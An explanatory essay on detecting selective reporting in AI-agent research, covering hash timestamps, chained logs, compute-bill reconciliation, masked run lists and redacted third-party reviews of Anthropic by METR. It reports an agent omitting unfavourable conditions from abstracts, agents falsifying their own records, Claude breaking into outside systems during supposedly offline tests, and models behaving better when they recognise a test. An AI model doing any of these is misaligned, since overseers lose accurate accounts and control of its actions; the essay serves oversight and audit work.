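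The plans revealed selective reporting that might not have been apparent from the results alone. In one project, the agent had planned control tests with scrambled data and written a rule for how the real data had to compare. The scrambled data changed the result about as much as the real data did, yet the abstract presented the effect without applying the rule. In another project, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results. The agent corrected both papers after the review.

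This evidence comes from five projects, with no comparison group of agents working without plans, so it shows that the method can catch such faults but not how often it does. The researcher had also preregistered the evaluation. He reports that he departed from that plan after seeing three results, when he decided to count the pilot as one of the five projects and cancelled the last one. The registration lets readers see that the plan changed.

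The agent's own records contained errors too. In three projects, after the software condensed the agent's conversation, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds. The researcher instead took all times from the records of a separate management agent. The errors were harmless here, but an agent that dates its own plans could make the same kind of mistake and date a plan earlier than a result it had already seen.

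### Fingerprints and outside timestamps

A hash function solves part of this problem by turning a file of any length into a short code that identifies it. SHA-256, the function used in that study, always produces a 64-character code. The same input always gives the same code, and even the slightest change gives a completely different one. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

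A developer can use a hash to commit to a plan without revealing it:

1. The developer calculates the plan's hash and sends only the hash to an outside timestamping service.
2. The service adds the date and time and signs the result digitally, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
3. When the study is over, the developer gives the reviewer the plan and the signed timestamp.
4. The reviewer calculates the plan's hash again and checks that it matches.

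A match proves that exactly this file existed by that time. It doesn't prove that the contents are true or that the developer had no results yet, and it doesn't show how many other plans the developer stamped. If a plan is short enough to guess, the developer should add random text before hashing it so that outsiders can't discover the plan by testing guesses against the hash.

Hashes can also make a log append-only in practice, meaning that people can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving a trace. Each entry's code is calculated from the entry and the code before it:

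code for entry n = hash(entry n, code for entry n − 1)

Suppose the developer of the chatbot in the 40-recipe example deletes run 22, the one that crashed. The code for run 23 depends on the code for run 22, so it changes, and so does every code after it. A reviewer who already has the original code for run 40 will see that the new one doesn't match it.

When the developer sends the codes matters, because a computer can recalculate the whole chain in a fraction of a second. If the developer sends the reviewer only one code, at the end of the project, they can delete entries beforehand and the shortened chain will show no sign of it. Sending a code every hour leaves much less time to do this. Git, the most common version-control system, links its entries in a similar way, but it normally takes their dates from the user's own computer and lets users rewrite the history in their own copy. A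 plan stored in Git therefore still needs an outside timestamp or a copy that someone else holds.

None of this reveals a run that the agent never logged. If the agent made 60 runs and logged only 40, the 40-entry chain would still be valid.

### Records that the agent does not write

Runs are less likely to go unlogged if the computing platform, rather than the agent, records them. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to processors, can create a log entry for each job before any of the agent's code starts. The gateway that carries requests to a language model can store each request and answer. An agent then can't leave out a run by forgetting to log it or by writing a script that never calls the experiment tracker.

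The platform still records jobs but not their purpose, and like a tracker, it may show only one entry for a script that trains ten models. The developer may also control the platform and can exclude a machine from it. Records kept by a separate cloud company are stronger evidence because the developer can't edit them.

Automatic capture can also lose data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts after a security incident involving OpenAI's agents. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' software containers had been reset. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed approximate ones and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Some agents had also falsified parts of their own records,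 so a reviewer can't assume that an agent has left its log unaltered.

The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so even an undamaged trace log omits part of the process.

### 1,000 GPU-hours billed, 820 accounted for

A reviewer can compare the run list with the computing bill. Suppose a cloud company billed a project for 1,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor rented for one hour each), but the runs on the developer's list add up to 820. That leaves 180 hours (18%) unaccounted for.

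If each run takes half an hour on one processor, as in Anthropic's August study, the missing hours could hold up to 360 unlisted runs. They could also have an innocent explanation. Cloud companies charge for rented machines even when nothing is running on them, and a project uses processors for work that nobody would call a run. After asking questions, the reviewer might be able to divide up the bill like this:

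| Use | GPU-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Listed runs | 820 | Run list, checked against the scheduler |
| Rented machines standing idle | 90 | The cloud company's usage data |
| Scoring the trained models | 40 | Evaluation logs |
| Jobs that crashed before the tracker started | 20 | Scheduler |
| Unexplained | 30 | None |

The last line leaves room for 60 half-hour runs. The 20 hours of crashed jobs belong on the run list too.

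How much the gap matters depends on which runs might be missing. If the 820 hours cover 1,640 runs of equally good methods, adding 360 more would raise the expected lead of the best score by only about 0.05 standard errors. For a simple correction for luck, the reviewer could assume that all 360 took place. But a much smaller gap could hide more damaging results. If the developer had repeated the winning run with five new seeds and got poor results each time, those repeats would take 2.5 hours, or 0.25% of the bill, which is too small a difference for any reviewer to query.

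A list of runs can match the graphics processor hours billed exactly and still be incomplete. The developer might have run other experiments on its own machines or through another account, or overstated how long the listed runs took. Discarded analyses may not have used a graphics processor, and experiments that only send prompts to a hosted model appear on a different bill. If the listed runs add up to more hours than were billed, either some entries are wrong or the developer used hardware that the bill doesn't cover.

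Reconciliation works best for a small team that rents all its computing from one company. A large developer with its own data centre produces its own usage figures, so the reviewer compares two records from the same source. The comparison can still catch mistakes, and a developer who wanted to hide a run would have to alter both records.

### Checking a random sample

Reading every record takes too long, so a reviewer may pick some at random. Choosing 50 runs from the developer's list and asking for their code and logs tests whether the listed runs are real, but it can't find runs missing from the list. To find those, the reviewer has to sample from another record, such as the scheduler's jobs or the cloud company's invoices, and check whether each sampled item appears on the developer's list.

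METR did something similar with messages that the agents in its investigation had left on a shared server, which kept its own copy. The investigators chose 100 of the messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the server.

If a share q of the jobs is missing from the run list, a random sample of n jobs will include at least one of them with a probability of

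1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 5% of jobs are missing from the record, a random sample of 59 jobs has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% are missing, the same chance requires a sample of 299. Sampling can therefore expose a habit of leaving runs out, but it is unlikely to find a single important omission. If one job out of 1,640 is missing, a sample of 59 will include it less than 4% of the time.

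The reviewer should draw the sample only after the developer has handed over the list or its hash, so that nobody can repair the chosen entries first. The developer also shouldn't choose the material the reviewer sees. METR's investigators depended on OpenAI to choose theirs. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and received a much broader set after they pointed out how incomplete the data were. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

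### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

An honest developer can still hand over an incomplete record, because it may not know where all the relevant files are. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic tried to find every case in which Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It identified roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, had AI agents search them, and disclosed three incidents on July 30.

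The company had searched only some of its records and missed a relevant set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling files for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents, and found a fourth case, from January. Better logging would not have helped, because the records had already existed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. These came from many kinds of evaluation, training environments and subagents, which are agents that other agents start. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

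Reviewers could use the same test of finding known cases again, by checking whether a developer's search returns runs they already know about from another source. This is useful, but it is only a weak test of whether the search would find an unfamiliar case, since the people who designed the search knew what the four incidents looked like. Reviewers could also ask the developer to state which projects, accounts and machines it searched, as well as what it found, because an outsider who sees only the resulting list can't tell that a whole folder is missing.

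## What could full records give away, and how can disclosure be limited?

A developer that has found all its records may still refuse to hand them over. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons apply to parts of a complete experiment record, but seldom to the parts that expose selective reporting, because a reviewer can usually detect it from the number of runs, their scores and the rule for choosing a winner. Disclosure is harder to limit when the reviewer needs the confidential figures to detect selective reporting.

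### What each layer could reveal

| Layer | What it could give away | What a reviewer needs from it to detect selective reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Future products and lines of research | The measure of success and the rules for stopping and choosing |
| Run list | Unreleased models and their scores, training settings, and which settings fail | The number of runs, their scores and what became of each |
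| Code | Training methods, third parties' code, passwords left in scripts | The scoring code, and a way to tell whether two runs used the same code |
| Training and test data | Personal data, dangerous material, the answers to secret tests | The result on each question, without its text |
| Trace logs | All of the above, plus security weaknesses and the model's reasoning | The passages about a disputed choice |
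| Trained weights | The model itself | Nothing, unless the reviewer wants to test the model again |
| Discarded analyses | Usually little beyond the data they used | Every measure the agent tried, with its result |

Trace logs are the hardest layer to clean because an agent may print a password or a customer's name in the middle of ordinary output. They can also expose people outside the research. For example, a full transcript of one of Claude's four break-ins could show an attacker how Claude got in. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an outside partner built the tests involved, so the logs may also contain code that Anthropic has no right to publish.

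Some test content is dangerous to publish, such as correct answers to a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Publishing even harmless questions can stop a test from measuring ability, because later models may train on them.

Developers also have reason to withhold a model's reasoning because a rival could train its own model to imitate it. Sato, a METR staff member, says that METR cut some longer extracts of reasoning from its public evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, and that none of the cuts affected its conclusions.

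### What a failed run is worth

Lawyers call knowledge of what does not work *negative know-how*. A rival who learns that 39 of 40 recipes failed can skip those 39 and spend the money elsewhere.

American law can protect such knowledge as a trade secret. Almost every US state has adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law. It protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The drafters' official comment includes the results of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 has a similar definition but doesn't mention failures.

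Publishing a trade secret ends its legal protection, but showing it to a reviewer who has agreed to keep it confidential normally does not. Trade-secret law is therefore a reason to limit who sees a record, but a weak reason to withhold it from everyone. The protection is narrower than a patent's, because a rival may lawfully run the same experiments and discover the same failures. It is also hard to prove that a rival misused knowledge of failed experiments, since using it means not running them. For both reasons, a developer may reasonably trust keeping its records secret more than suing over their misuse.

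The value of a failed run to a competitor depends mostly on what it would cost to repeat. By the earlier estimate, the main searches in Anthropic's August study cost between $12,000 and $53,000, or about $7 to $33 for each of the 1,601 methods. A large competitor would save very little money by learning which methods failed. A failed training run on a frontier model can cost far more, and knowing about it in advance could save a rival months. So the commercial objection to disclosure is much stronger for frontier training than for cheap experiments on small models, even when the same company runs both.

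What the rival would use the knowledge for also matters. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly through what they publish, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. This supports the developers' premise that rivals will read whatever they release. But Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies to publish enough about their safety methods for competitors to copy them. The researchers behind Anthropic's April study made a similar case for an archive of negative results. If a failed run tested a way to make models less deceptive, most people would want other companies to know about it.

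Developers can also object that a reviewer's copy gives thieves a second target. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents it considered near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried, without success, to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security. It also sorts confidential material into six levels and limits which of its own staff know what, according to an account of its policy (METR, 2026). Sending a reviewer every trace log and model would still add a real risk, much larger than the risk of sending a short list.

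### Masking a run list

Suppose that the chatbot in the 40-recipe example is an unreleased model, and that its developer wants to hide the model's name, the training data and the learning rates. Suppose also that the agent repeated recipe 23 with a second seed, as run 41. The developer can replace each name or setting with a label and leave everything else alone. Five lines of the masked list might look like this:

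| Run | Model | Data | Learning rate | Seed | Agreement with false statements | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | M1 | D2 | L2 | 1 | 27% | Finished, left out |
| 22 | M1 | D2 | L1 | 1 | No score | Crashed |
| 23 | M1 | D1 | L2 | 1 | 21% | Reported |
| 24 | M1 | D1 | L3 | 1 | 29% at the halfway point | Stopped early |
| 41 | M1 | D1 | L2 | 2 | 26% | Finished, left out |

With the list, the developer states that the agent started 41 runs, of which 30 finished, 6 stopped early and 5 crashed, and that it reported the finished run with the lowest rate. A reviewer can correct the winning score for the number of runs and see that run 41 repeated run 23 with a different seed and did five points worse, so luck may account for much of the reported gain. A rival learns that one learning rate caused a crash, but not what that rate was.

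The same label must always stand for the same setting, or the repeat would look like a new recipe. The developer should assign the labels in random order, because L1, L2 and L3 might otherwise reveal which learning rate was highest. The developer also has to remove the reason for the crash, because "training became unstable" would suggest that L1 was high. Leaving out the reason makes the masked list less useful to anyone who wants to build on the method.

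A dishonest developer could label the data in run 41 "D3" to hide the repeat. To prevent this, the developer can give the reviewer a hash of the unmasked list along with the masked list. A reviewer under contract can later compare a random sample of masked lines with the originals.

Scores can also be sensitive, because they show how capable an unreleased model is. The developer can hide them by subtracting the same number from every score, which doesn't change the spread or the winner's lead. The reviewer then needs a separate figure for the noise, because it depends on the true rate. On 200 questions, the standard error is 2.9 points at a rate of 21% and 3.5 points at 50%, where it is highest. A reviewer who doesn't know the rate can use 3.5 as an upper limit. Rounding the number of runs would barely affect the correction, but the reviewer could no longer compare the count with the computing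 bill.

Developers already mask some model names. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of July, calls an unreleased one "Model 2".

Masking also works for records other than experiments. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anyone with a table of each person's answers, with names removed, could have found the same mistake.

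### When the secret figures are the evidence

Masking is much less useful when the claim under review is about the secret information itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from two stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. If labels had replaced those figures, METR would have had nothing to analyse.

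METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its rivals speed up. METR adds that some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how redactions affected readers of METR's analysis of Anthropic's progress. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The public can check the part of the analysis based on benchmarks, but its estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions. METR concedes that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Anthropic co-founder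 Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could show other labs how to go faster.

That defence is credible for training measurements but less convincing for another difference Brinsa describes, between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and judged that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public statement matched the central estimate but omitted how close it was to 2 and the caveat that the speedup might exceed it. Publishing that caveat would hardly have helped a competitor train a better model.

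METR had the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Ways to limit access

A developer that won't publish a record can still let someone see it.

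| Form of access | What the public can read | Main cost in independence |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The record with passages removed | The developer chooses what to remove |
| Named reviewers under contract | The reviewers' report | The contract may let the developer cut or block the report |
| Reading on the developer's premises | The reviewers' report | The developer controls the building, the computers and future access |
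| An intermediary that reports only findings | Conclusions, often covering several developers | Readers can't check the intermediary's judgement |
| Delayed release | Eventually, the record | Small, but the evidence may arrive after the decision |

Redactions are easier to trust when an outsider has read the hidden text. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the redactions, and METR commented on the redactions. In a later review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public version lacked and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Such a reviewer can at least warn readers if the missing text changes the conclusion. European courts went further with drug companies, requiring them to justify each passage they want to keep secret.

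A contract protects trade secrets and lets a reviewer ask for more than the developer first offered. But if it requires the reviewer to get the developer's permission to publish, the developer can stop the reviewer from warning anyone.

Having reviewers read the records on the premises removes the risk of a second copy. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access much like an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. But Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from METR's November assessment and could decline individual requests for data.

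In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Anthropic's chief executive had compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges suggests that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

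Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company under review, but that would not exclude reviewers who have friends there. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence that the ties between them have not silenced it. But outsiders can't see what METR chose not to pursue, and any reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism.

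An intermediary can collect secrets from competitors who would not show them to each other. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR information about the risks from AI agents inside their companies. The final report did not need their approval, although METR did not design the exercise as a robust way to hold them to account. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a machine-generated summary, a company could redact claims or withdraw silently. Silent withdrawal allows selective reporting at the level of companies rather than runs, because readers who see four participants can't tell whether a fifth withdrew.

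Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was thorough or lenient. Cotra admits that redactions and limited staff time make full openness impossible. When METR investigated the security incident involving OpenAI's agents, it published an account of its methods but not its prompts or code.

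Delaying publication works for secrets that lose their value over time. A model's name stops being confidential once the developer releases the model, and rivals may soon find a better training method for themselves. The developer could deposit the full record with an outsider immediately, so that it couldn't be edited later, and set a date for publication. Dangerous test content and personal data would still need redaction, because time doesn't reliably make them harmless. Delay also doesn't help anyone who has to decide before the record is published. Even without a deliberate delay, METR's reviews of the models that Anthropic had on July 15 appeared on October 20 and November 5, more than three months later.

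### METR's October review

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from alignment failures in its models was low. Their October 20 review shows how much a reviewer can learn from a developer's unredacted report without any of the records behind it.

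METR's reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They did not have the new form of access that the embedded team later received, because Anthropic had engaged them before announcing it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but did not alter its conclusions.

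The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report explains in a long appendix how that monitoring works, but it omits some of the evidence against it. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since examples of behaviour that a monitor handles badly could help someone evade it. It could have protected those details and still corrected readers' impression of the monitoring by publishing a masked list, with one line per case giving its severity and whether the monitor caught it.

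Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers could not have learned how representative the examples were by reading more of Anthropic's text. Even an unredacted report contains only the cases its writers picked, and a handful of failures doesn't show whether the monitor missed 5 cases out of 50 or 5 out of 5,000. To find out, the reviewers would have needed a count of all the cases or permission to draw a random sample from the monitoring logs.

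METR's November assessment drew on far more internal data, but the public saw less of the evidence behind it. The terms of the assessment did allow METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

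## How much of the record should be required, and for which results?

METR and Anthropic decided separately for each assessment what METR could see. A journal, a conference or a regulator needs a general rule, but no single rule suits every kind of result. Reviewers don't need the history of a computer-checked proof. A benchmark gain is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries it took, and a claim that tests found nothing dangerous depends heavily on how people ran those tests. Current rules rarely mention abandoned runs.

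### Five conditions of review

Suppose the developer of the 40 chatbot recipes submits its paper on recipe 23. The table compares five things that the reviewer might receive.

| What the reviewer gets | What it catches | What it misses | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code | Faults in the final code, such as training on test data, and mismatches between code and paper | The number of tries, and discarded analyses | Low, and many authors already supply both |
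| Run list and selection rule | The number of tries, repeated configurations, early stops, and a winner chosen by its test score | False entries, unlisted runs, and the reasons for a decision | Low, because software writes most of the list and a person can read it |
| Run list and a random sample of full trace logs | Everything a run list reveals, plus habitual false or careless entries | A single hidden fault, and runs that nobody logged | Moderate, because the developer must keep every log but the reviewer reads few |
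| Everything | In principle, any fault that left a trace | Runs that nobody logged, and whatever nobody reads | High in reading time, false alarms and confidentiality |
| A fresh independent test, without records | Inflation by luck, even if the developer hid most of its runs | How the result came about, and most rare failures | Small for cheap models, very large for frontier training |

A reviewer with only the paper and code can retrain recipe 23 with a new seed, which may show that the original training run was lucky. But if recipe 23 ranked first because it happened to suit the test statements, it will probably suit them again, and the rerun will seem to confirm an inflated result.

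The selection rule can be as short as "the finished run with the lowest rate of agreement on the test statements". A reviewer can check it against the list of runs. If another finished run has a lower rate than the reported one, the agent did not follow the rule, and the reviewer can ask why. For most papers, a list and a rule give the best balance of usefulness and effort, though the reviewer has to trust that the entries are accurate.

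Reviewers can test that trust by checking a random sample of trace logs. Under the earlier assumptions about length and price, an AI auditor could read 59 transcripts from Anthropic's August study for $59 to $295, and a person could then check the passages it flagged. Since the developer can't predict which logs the reviewer will pick, it also has a reason to keep all of them accurate.

Luo and colleagues would require logs of the entire process, though they did not test whether a list of the runs would work as well. A compromise would be to require developers to keep everything but hand over only the list at first, and to entitle reviewers to ask for more. American institutions handle records in misconduct cases similarly.

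The fresh test is the only condition that works without the developer's cooperation over records, but it has to be large enough. With a one-sided 5% threshold, it needs about 290 fresh statements per model for an 80% chance of confirming a true drop from 30% to 21%, and about 2,800 for a drop from 30% to 27%. The developer also can't be allowed to resubmit until it passes, because that would make the test part of the search.

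### A proof stands however many attempts failed

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026. The problem dates from the late 1970s and concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, both calculations take every way of picking one entry from each row and column, and multiply the entries in each pick. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half.

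The minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. If the AI had failed 10,000 times first, the accepted proof would be just as good, because the chance that a proof checker accepts a wrong proof is close to zero. In the earlier formula for the chance of at least one false positive, 1 − (1 − α)^N, that chance is α and the number of attempts is N. Even if α were one in a billion, a million independent attempts would have only a 0.1% chance of getting a false proof accepted.

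Attempts by an AI model aren't really independent, and a long search could find a bug in the checker. The formal statement might also differ from the theorem in the paper's title. A reviewer can deal with both problems without seeing the failed attempts, by reading the definitions and the final statement, checking that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and running it through a second checker.

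Ding and colleagues call formal theorem proving the purest case of built-in verification. They place executable tests and physical experiments below it, with human judgment and a model's own opinion near the bottom. The history of runs behind a result matters more when the check on that result is weaker. For instance, an automated laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds in physical experiments, but other scientists later questioned the measurements it had used to identify them and count them as successes.

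The Conference for AI Scientists, an online event for research done largely by AI, has a separate track for problems with objectively checkable solutions, such as packing shapes into a small space. According to CAISc 2026's *Conference For AI Scientists*, researchers in that track must submit something a program can verify as well as a manuscript. Anyone can measure whether one packing is tighter than another, and the answer doesn't depend on how many arrangements the agent tried.

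The failures matter again if the claim is about the prover instead of the theorem. A company that announces one solved problem has shown that its model can solve that problem. Readers who want to know how often the model solves such problems need to know how many it attempted.

### A benchmark gain depends on the number of tries

Suppose the developer tested each chatbot recipe on 200 statements. If a recipe had no effect and the true rate of agreement stayed at 30%, the chance of measuring 21% or less would be about 0.3%. A reader who thinks the agent tried only recipe 23 can reasonably dismiss luck as an explanation. But if the agent tried 40 recipes, none of which had any effect, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would measure 21% or less is about 11%. Knowing how many recipes the agent tried is therefore enough to make luck a serious possibility.

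For such results, authors should at least supply the run list and the selection rule. A fresh test is better evidence, and it is worth running if someone plans to act on the result or if the gain is only slightly larger than what luck would add. If no fresh data exist, reviewers need a list of the analyses tried, with the code for each.

### A safety claim depends on how people looked

Developers often support a safety claim by reporting that their tests found nothing bad. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault, and that any one audit has a 30% chance of exposing it. A single audit will miss the fault 70% of the time. If five independent audits all come back clean, the result is much more reassuring, because the chance that all five would miss it is

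0.7^5 = 17%.

But a developer could also run five audits and report only a clean one. The chance that at least one of the five misses the fault is

1 − 0.3^5 = 99.8%.

So extra audits strengthen the claim if the developer reports them all, and make a misleading claim easier if it doesn't.

The number of trials also limits what a clean result can rule out. If n independent trials produce no failures, reviewers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred conversations without a failure rule out rates above roughly 1% at that confidence level. A model with a failure rate just under that limit could fail almost 10,000 times in a million conversations.

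Omitting one run matters far more for a safety claim than for a benchmark result. Leaving one poor recipe out of a list of 40 hardly changes the correction for luck, but if a developer leaves out the one audit in which the model helped with a dangerous request, its claim that no audit found a problem is false. A small random sample of logs would probably miss that omission, so a reviewer of a safety claim needs a list of all the audits, checked against a record that the developer doesn't control.

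The reviewer also needs some full trace logs, because a "clean" audit may not have been a real attempt. A tool may have crashed, the auditing model may have stopped after one polite question, or the model under test may have recognised the test and behaved unusually well. The reviewer couldn't see any of this in a list with "no problem found" in every row. In its August study, Anthropic published average ratings from its Petri audits without the conversations, so outsiders can't judge how hard the auditor pressed the model.

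Which records are searched also matters. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by Claude found three incidents but missed a fourth, which was in transcripts the search had not covered. So when the decision is whether to release a powerful model, the reviewer should run its own tests as well as see the developer's records. Those tests may also miss rare faults, but the developer can't choose which results from them to report.

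### Objections to a disclosure rule

Researchers may try fewer unusual ideas if outside reviewers will see every failure. Or they may run early trials on a machine that keeps no log, which would leave the record less complete than before. If reviewers reward short lists of runs, developers could also have their agents combine ten runs into one script.

The statistical penalty for exploring is small, since 300 tries inflate the best score only slightly more than 150 do. The greater danger is that a referee will see 39 failed runs as a sign of poor work. NeurIPS has the same problem with authors who fear that admitting limitations will get their paper rejected, and it promises to instruct referees not to penalise such honesty. It could do the same for failed runs. A rule could also let the developer keep early exploration private, as medicine does, if the developer registers and reports a final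 test on fresh data.

Conferences struggle to review papers even without logs. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference, AI agents were both the main authors and the first reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, by the organisers Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), reports that three AI models reviewed each of the 253 complete submissions, and that human experts assessed only the 79 with the highest scores. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. The average correlation between two AI reviewers was 0.48.

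Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that the authors had not finished the experiments on all three datasets, or that "only the positive results were cherry-picked for presentation". A list of runs could have shown which explanation was right, and it would have taken a few minutes to read. The complete logs would have given an overly generous AI reviewer much more material to misjudge. Newer models may be better reviewers, but that risk is still a reason not to make anyone read everything, though it is only a weak reason not to require a list.

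NeurIPS ran into the problem of false accusations in 2026 with position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. The track's rules required people to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. NeurIPS (2026) reports that an AI detector called Pangram gave 273 of 969 submissions the highest possible score. After further tests with shorter passages, the chairs rejected 178 submissions without the usual right of appeal. For another 123, they asked for an audit trail, including a version of the paper from before its authors used AI and one from just after.

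The chairs put the burden of proof on authors who use AI extensively and expect such audit trails to become normal. Their policy concerns who wrote the text, and it would be unfair to apply it to selective reporting because detection there is much less accurate. The chairs cite audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%, or at most about one in 969 human-written papers. Luo and colleagues measured a 27% false-positive rate for detecting post-hoc selection, and at that rate an auditor would wrongly flag about 260 of 969 sound papers.

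A flag from such an auditor should therefore lead to a question for the author, never directly to a rejection. The record can also protect an accused author, for instance by showing that an agent repeated a run to measure noise, which would be much harder to prove without logs.

Disclosure rules could favor rich laboratories, because a large company can run more experiments than a university group, pay for fresh tests and hire people to prepare its records. The cost of complying depends on what the rule requires. A list of runs is almost free, but storing every trained model or commissioning an independent test may not be. If a conference wants fresh tests, it or a funder should pay for those that small teams can't afford.

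Disclosure could even help poorer laboratories, because readers who know how many settings each team tried can compare the methods at equal effort. Exemptions are more likely than disclosure itself to favour rich laboratories. NeurIPS accepts "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer to the question about open code in its checklist guidelines. If a similar answer could excuse a missing run list, companies would use it more often than universities, which have fewer trade secrets. A masked list would make that excuse mostly unnecessary.

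One argument for requiring replication instead of records is that the number of earlier attempts hardly matters if an independent team gets the same result on fresh data. This argument mostly holds for cheap experiments on small models, where money will often do more good if spent on a fresh test than on reading logs.

The case for relying on replication instead of the full record is weaker for a frontier training run, which few outsiders could afford to repeat, and for a safety decision that someone must make this month. Replications can also be reported selectively. If three teams try to repeat a result and only the successful one publishes, readers are misled again. When a replication fails, the cause may be luck in the original study, a missing detail or a difference in software, and the original records help to tell these apart. The records also help replicators decide where to spend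 their money, because a method picked as the best of 40 tries needs checking more urgently than one that worked the first time.

### What conferences ask for

None of the main rules for AI-written research clearly requires a list of abandoned runs. NeurIPS comes closest by asking authors to disclose any extra computing power used for failed or preliminary experiments. This request appears in the guidance to a checklist question about the resources needed to reproduce the paper, alongside requests for the computing power used for each run and an estimate of the total.

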